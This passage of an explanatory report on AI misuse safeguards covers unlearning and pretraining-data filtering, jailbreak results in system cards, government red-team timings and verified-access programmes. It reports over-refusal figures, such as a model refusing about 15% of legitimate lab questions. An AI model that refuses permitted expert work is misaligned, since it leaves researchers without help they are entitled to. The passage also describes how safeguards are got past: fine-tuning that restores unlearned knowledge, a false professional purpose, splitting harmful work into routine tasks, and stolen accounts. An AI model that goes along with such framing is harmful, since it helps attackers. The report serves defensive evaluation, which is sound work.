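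The original weights still contain whatever they contained before, so a small change might make the knowledge usable again. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed this for RMU, one of the leading unlearning methods at the time. Fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject recovered most of the hazardous abilities. Those examples could not have taught the model the subject, so the knowledge must still have been there.

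Łucki and colleagues also recovered most of the hazardous abilities by removing particular directions from the model's activations. An attacker who can only chat with the model could not use either method. But the researchers also found that some jailbreaks that earlier studies had reported as ineffective against unlearning could work when applied carefully. They question whether unlearning really differs from ordinary safety training.

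*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites several other studies that reached similar conclusions, including work by Deeb and Roger on whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights. In these studies, at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning could undo the existing safeguards.

### Leaving hazardous text out of pre-training

*Pretraining-data filtering* removes text on a hazardous subject before training begins, because a model can't recover what it never learned. To test it properly, researchers have to train models from scratch, which is expensive, so open research on it uses small models.

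O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted the models to lack the knowledge tested by the biology part of WMDP. The questions in that part serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier selects which of the remaining documents to discard. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more blocklisted terms, which removed about 8% of the main training documents and 9% of those in a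 final phase.

The researchers corrected the test before using it, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option questions, where random guessing would score 25%. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

On the harder version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge slightly more. Filtering was more durable when the researchers tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia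 text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. A company that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on its own documents might therefore remove the safeguard accidentally.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and an attacker with that much computing power could probably get more. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training text would be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, though nobody yet knows how much text a determined attacker would need.

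Filtering did not noticeably reduce scores on general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. But these models were weak even without filtering. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the original WMDP biology questions, only slightly more than it would get by always picking the longest answer. A stronger model might learn more from the text left after filtering, or infer more of what was removed.

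They also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the models false information about the hazardous subject. This gave no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the subject. They suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess, and that the false facts were too disconnected to form coherent beliefs.

### Filtering parts of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) made the filter more precise by judging individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about Australian politics mentions Canberra once, a document filter has to discard the article or leave the name in, but a token filter can hide the name and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford either let the model read the unwanted tokens without learning to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

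The researchers used models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and their written answers to medical questions were correct about a tenth as often as an unfiltered model's. The researchers saw no noticeable loss on multiple-choice questions about biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

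The effect grew with the size of the model. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need only about one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text as well as the model trained with token removal. For document filtering, the ratio was about one thirtieth. The trend matters more than the figure of 7,000, which seems to be extrapolated from well below the smallest model, since the computation used to train the models spans only a factor of about 100. Such a trend would be unusual for a safeguard, since Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued that larger models have more abilities for safety training to cover.

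More precise filtering does less harm to neighbouring subjects, but it still does some. Rathi and Radford varied how much text they filtered, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, in models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens harmed the models' prediction of biology papers less than filtering whole documents did. They also report that their filtered models were ten times more resistant to fine-tuning attacks than models treated with a leading unlearning method.

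A model may need to know about a danger in order to refuse requests about it. Some earlier studies found that removing toxic text from the training data made models harder to train to respond safely to it. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine, where their filtered models generalised better from refusal training than an unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that rudeness or a willingness to help with crime needs no precise information and can emerge from many kinds of text, whereas technical facts appear in a small share of documents.

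If they are right, filtering would help with only some of the harms in this field. It could keep a model from learning a specialised laboratory technique, but would do little about harassment, disinformation or fraud, which make up a large part of tests like JailbreakBench and mostly require ordinary writing ability.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, several developers had mentioned filtering harmful content by 2025, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing adult content and sensitive personal information from a model's pre-training data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

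### What a filtered model can still do

A model that never learned a hazardous fact in training can still use it when the fact appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy with it. When the researchers supplied the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking was a better defence because it impaired the model's ability to use information in the text as well as to recall it. But no defence they tried, alone or in combination, held up when they fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with the questions.

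An attacker who already has the hazardous text needs a model less. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about search tools, which a person could use directly. It applies less well to someone who has a technical paper but can't understand it, because language models are especially good at explaining difficult text.

This weakness affects only some knowledge-driven jailbreaks. In the attacks of Hung and colleagues, the harmful content comes mostly from the model's weights, so a filtered model might comply just as often but produce little harmful information. It might also invent an answer that a lenient judge model would count as a success. Neither filtering study tested this kind of attack, and O'Brien and colleagues gave their models no chat training, so the models cannot hold a realistic conversation.

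Facts that can be inferred from other facts are harder to filter out of training data. A filter that removed every statement of Australia's capital would probably leave many articles that reveal it by saying where parliament sits. If the filter removed those too, the model would know less about Australian politics. Dangerous subjects pose the same problem, because the individual facts often belong to ordinary chemistry or biology. Filtering would also have made no difference in the experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which the strong model supplied only competent, harmless code.

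These defences are likely to disadvantage legitimate experts most, and the studies provide little evidence of how much. O'Brien and colleagues tested for damage to ordinary biology knowledge with school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with the knowledge they wanted to remove. That was sensible for measuring side effects, but a virologist would notice the loss in those subjects. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, which used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous subject, the disadvantaged experts would be doctors.

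A model that lacks dual-use knowledge can't offer it even to users the provider trusts, whereas a guardrail can make exceptions for them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving the model the missing knowledge as text to read. A provider could keep dual-use material in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working with approved users. This would work only while the provider controls the model, because someone who downloads the weights can supply any text they like. The provider would also have to decide which users to approve, for example which virologists.

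## What developers and government testers report about deployed systems

Most of the attacks described so far targeted a model with few or no external safeguards. Deployed products such as ChatGPT and Claude add filters that check the conversation, and their providers keep a record of each account. Evidence about these systems comes mainly from *system cards*, the documents that developers publish with a new model to describe how they tested it. Government testers have made some independent measurements, and reports of real misuse describe what attackers have tried.

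System cards cover newer models than most academic studies do, and developers can test with difficult requests from real users. But they choose which tests to run and which results to publish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, summarises an internal report on the model's safeguards and leaves out details that might help attackers. That is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders can't tell whether the full report is less favourable.

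### Jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's main jailbreak test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models wrote the prompts. The table shows how often each tested model withheld unsafe help without the external filters used in deployment.

| Prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
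| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The first column exaggerates the improvement. The prompts were meant to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on them, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* nevertheless cites the cybersecurity result as a rise from 59% to 91.5%. A fair comparison would give the attacking models as long to work on Astra as they had on its predecessors.

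Astra's own scores are more informative because half the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied none of Astra's training data. Even if all of Astra's failures were in that half, it would have failed on 5.4% of the high-risk biology prompts and 17% of the cybersecurity prompts from that attacker. Its training therefore carried over to at least one new attacker.

A patient attacker can try more than once, however. If each attempt had a 2.7% chance of success, as the first row suggests, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed about 42% of the time. OpenAI's second test allows for repeated attempts. Attackers talk to the model over several turns and adjust to its answers, and the model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it withstands all *n*. Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers, which were also new to it, but the system card gives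 the results only in a chart.

This second test is the closest to the conversational attacks of Hung and colleagues and of Ding and colleagues. But OpenAI sorts its static results by type of harm, not method of attack, so they don't show how Astra responds to a research paper or a claimed profession.

OpenAI also had four private companies attack Astra with its safeguards in place, and told them which safeguard had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that both unlocked prohibited behaviour and left the model competent enough to carry it out. However, OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The company says it has added mitigations.

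These criteria probably exclude most decomposition attacks, because an answer the policy permits is not prohibited behaviour, whatever the attacker later does with it. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI warns that a user can combine permitted steps from several sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole. It also says it worries less about any single biology answer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help. If so, an attack success rate, which counts one harmful answer as a success, may be a poor measure of whether the attacker could complete the harmful task.

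### Dual-use questions in biology

The card also reports results for biology requests without an added jailbreak. OpenAI tested the model alone, on prompts from real use, red-teaming and artificial data. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards on its own requests.

| Test | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, severe requests | Safety score | 0.943 | 0.998 |
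| OpenAI, dual-use requests | Safety score | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| OpenAI, benign requests | Score for avoiding over-refusal | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| SecureBio, requests it thought a model should refuse | Refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio, benign requests | Allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

In both tests, Astra was safer than its predecessor but refused more harmless requests. Over-refusal doubled from a very low level on OpenAI's measure and rose from 1% to 4.7% on SecureBio's.

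SecureBio also found that Astra gave substantive answers to about 17% of the requests it should have refused. This is much worse than OpenAI's scores suggest, even though SecureBio tested a version with safeguards. Most likely, the two organisations disagree about which requests are too dangerous to answer. SecureBio noted in an earlier assessment that answers it does not count as refusals can vary considerably in risk, so some of the 17% may be fairly harmless.

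Another of OpenAI's tests gives a rough idea of how often a working biologist would meet a refusal, which neither set of benign requests shows. Scientists wrote down laboratory procedures they had used, introduced mistakes, and asked what had gone wrong. Astra answered 48.4% of the 156 questions correctly. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 63.5%, so Astra must have refused about 15% of the questions. The same calculation gives 4% for a test based on well-known published procedures. Some of the refusals may be intentional, since the procedures include virology, but 15% is far more than the 2% implied by the benign prompts.

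OpenAI also trained Astra to use a stricter policy that covers more dual-use requests. In cybersecurity, the company applies a version of this policy to accounts that its monitoring rates as higher risk, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers because of what they asked before. This could help against decomposition if the attacker keeps using one account.

### Recent Claude models

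Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused ordinary requests. In multi-turn conversations, it handled biological weapons better than Claude Opus 5 did, but it did worse on surveillance and influence operations. Improvement in one field evidently does not always extend to others, much as Han and colleagues found when they trained medical models on general refusals.

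The trade-off was clearest in computer security. Without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious tasks least often. In similar coding tests, Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Neither result shows that the model had become better at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones.

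Anthropic uses classifiers outside the model to make up some of the difference. It has temporarily given Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin against security-related jailbreaks while it works on reducing false alarms. The classifiers therefore block more borderline requests, and a security researcher may find the deployed system stricter than the model's own behaviour suggests.

In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi writes that the model's classifiers trigger 85% less often than those on Claude Fable, partly because they allow users to analyse source code but not to search compiled programs for flaws. The drop may reflect fewer mistakes, a narrower definition of misuse, or both.

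Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where its standing instructions include safety reminders, than through an API without such instructions. Most academic attacks use an API, so their results may overstate how easily the same attacks would work on the website. Anthropic also found that some of Opus 5's answers about making risky activities less dangerous, known as harm reduction, were longer and more detailed than they should have been.

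### How long expert testers need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models from several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on about two years of tests and records how long experts took to find a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on many kinds of harmful request. The experts found one in every system they tested, but for biological misuse, the time they needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

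The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. That is a large improvement, but a specialist could still break the defence in a day. Anthropic's later classifiers took longer to break.

The figure of 40 comes from comparing only two models in one field, biology. The result may not hold for fraud or hacking, because protection varies substantially between developers and types of misuse, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Differences between developers also matter because an attacker can choose the weakest system.

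A jailbreak that takes hours to find can be copied within minutes once somebody publishes the method, until the developer blocks it. An attacker with a single question also doesn't need a universal jailbreak, so the hours that the institute measured could overstate the difficulty of a narrower attack, such as one based on connected facts.

### What real attackers have done

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. It said the group, which it calls GTG-1002, did this by pretending to do defensive security work and splitting the operation into tasks that looked routine. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations, improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began work on detecting such campaigns earlier.

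Real attackers have combined a false professional purpose with decomposition. The false purpose gave a plausible reason for the tasks, and dividing the work into separate tasks hid its overall aim. This supports the laboratory finding that a model's response to a request depends largely on the request's apparent purpose.

One case can't show how common these methods are. Providers can report only the misuse they detect, and they are less likely to notice an attacker who asks a few careful questions from several accounts than a large operation. Published cases therefore probably over-represent attacks that leave many traces. A fall in reported cases could mean that safeguards had improved or that attackers had become harder to find.

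Providers have since tried to look beyond single conversations. OpenAI can put suspicious accounts under extra monitoring, restrict what they may ask, or ban them. It has also tested Astra with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Those tests covered violence and self-harm, not technical knowledge. Companies that build products on OpenAI's API can attach an identifier to each user's requests so that OpenAI can trace those requests to one person.

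### Access by verified identity

A provider can also use *verified access*, which gives approved professionals fuller answers to dual-use questions and places stricter limits on everyone else.

The main argument for verified access is that text alone can't prove intent. Suppose the question writer for the Australian quiz asks the assistant to name the capital, to check the answer sheet. A player could type the same words and claim to be the question writer. Training wouldn't help the assistant tell them apart, but a separate login for the writer would. An attacker can easily imitate an expert but would find it harder to fake a verified employer.

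OpenAI runs one programme for computer security, called Trusted Access for Cyber or Daybreak, and another for biology. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), Astra can review code and repair flaws under ordinary access, but it refuses advanced requests such as creating a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real. Defenders use such exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, and attackers can use them to break in.

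OpenAI tested Astra on the same kinds of task with ordinary access and with Daybreak Blue, a level of access for approved defenders. Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploits with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming tasks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. On a separate set of advanced requests that went beyond the programme's purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5%, even with Daybreak Blue.

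These figures also show that, under the ordinary limits, a defender without approval gets almost no help with a routine part of the job, even though Astra can do it.

The biology programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, is for organisations. OpenAI checks the institution and the intended use, then allows answers on some higher-risk subjects. For ordinary users, the system may block requests such as help with a failed experiment on a respiratory virus. Neither programme turns off monitoring or permits the most dangerous kinds of help.

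Anthropic makes a similar division by offering one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 has stricter limits on dual-use requests, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser ones for vetted users. Anthropic accepts that its filters also block some harmless uses.

One objection to verified access is that it excludes people with good reasons to ask, which matters more as the public limits become stricter. A student, an independent researcher or a scientist at a small institute may know as much as an approved applicant but have no organisation to vouch for them. Individuals can apply to OpenAI's security programme, though the company is restricting security access in countries it considers high-risk. Its biology programme is for organisations.

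Verified access also reduces privacy. Applicants have to identify themselves, so the provider has a record linking a named person or institution to sensitive questions. A security company might have to discuss flaws that nobody has repaired yet, and a laboratory might have to reveal unpublished work. Continued monitoring helps make the programme safer, so the provider can't restore that privacy without weakening the protection.

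Approved accounts are also a target for theft, because someone who took over a Daybreak Blue account would no longer need a jailbreak for most proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI lists stolen accounts and use outside the approved purpose among the risks it plans for. Individual members must turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue, which makes theft harder but doesn't stop an approved employee from misusing the access. A well-funded group that already pretends to be a security company in its prompts might also try to get access by registering a real company.
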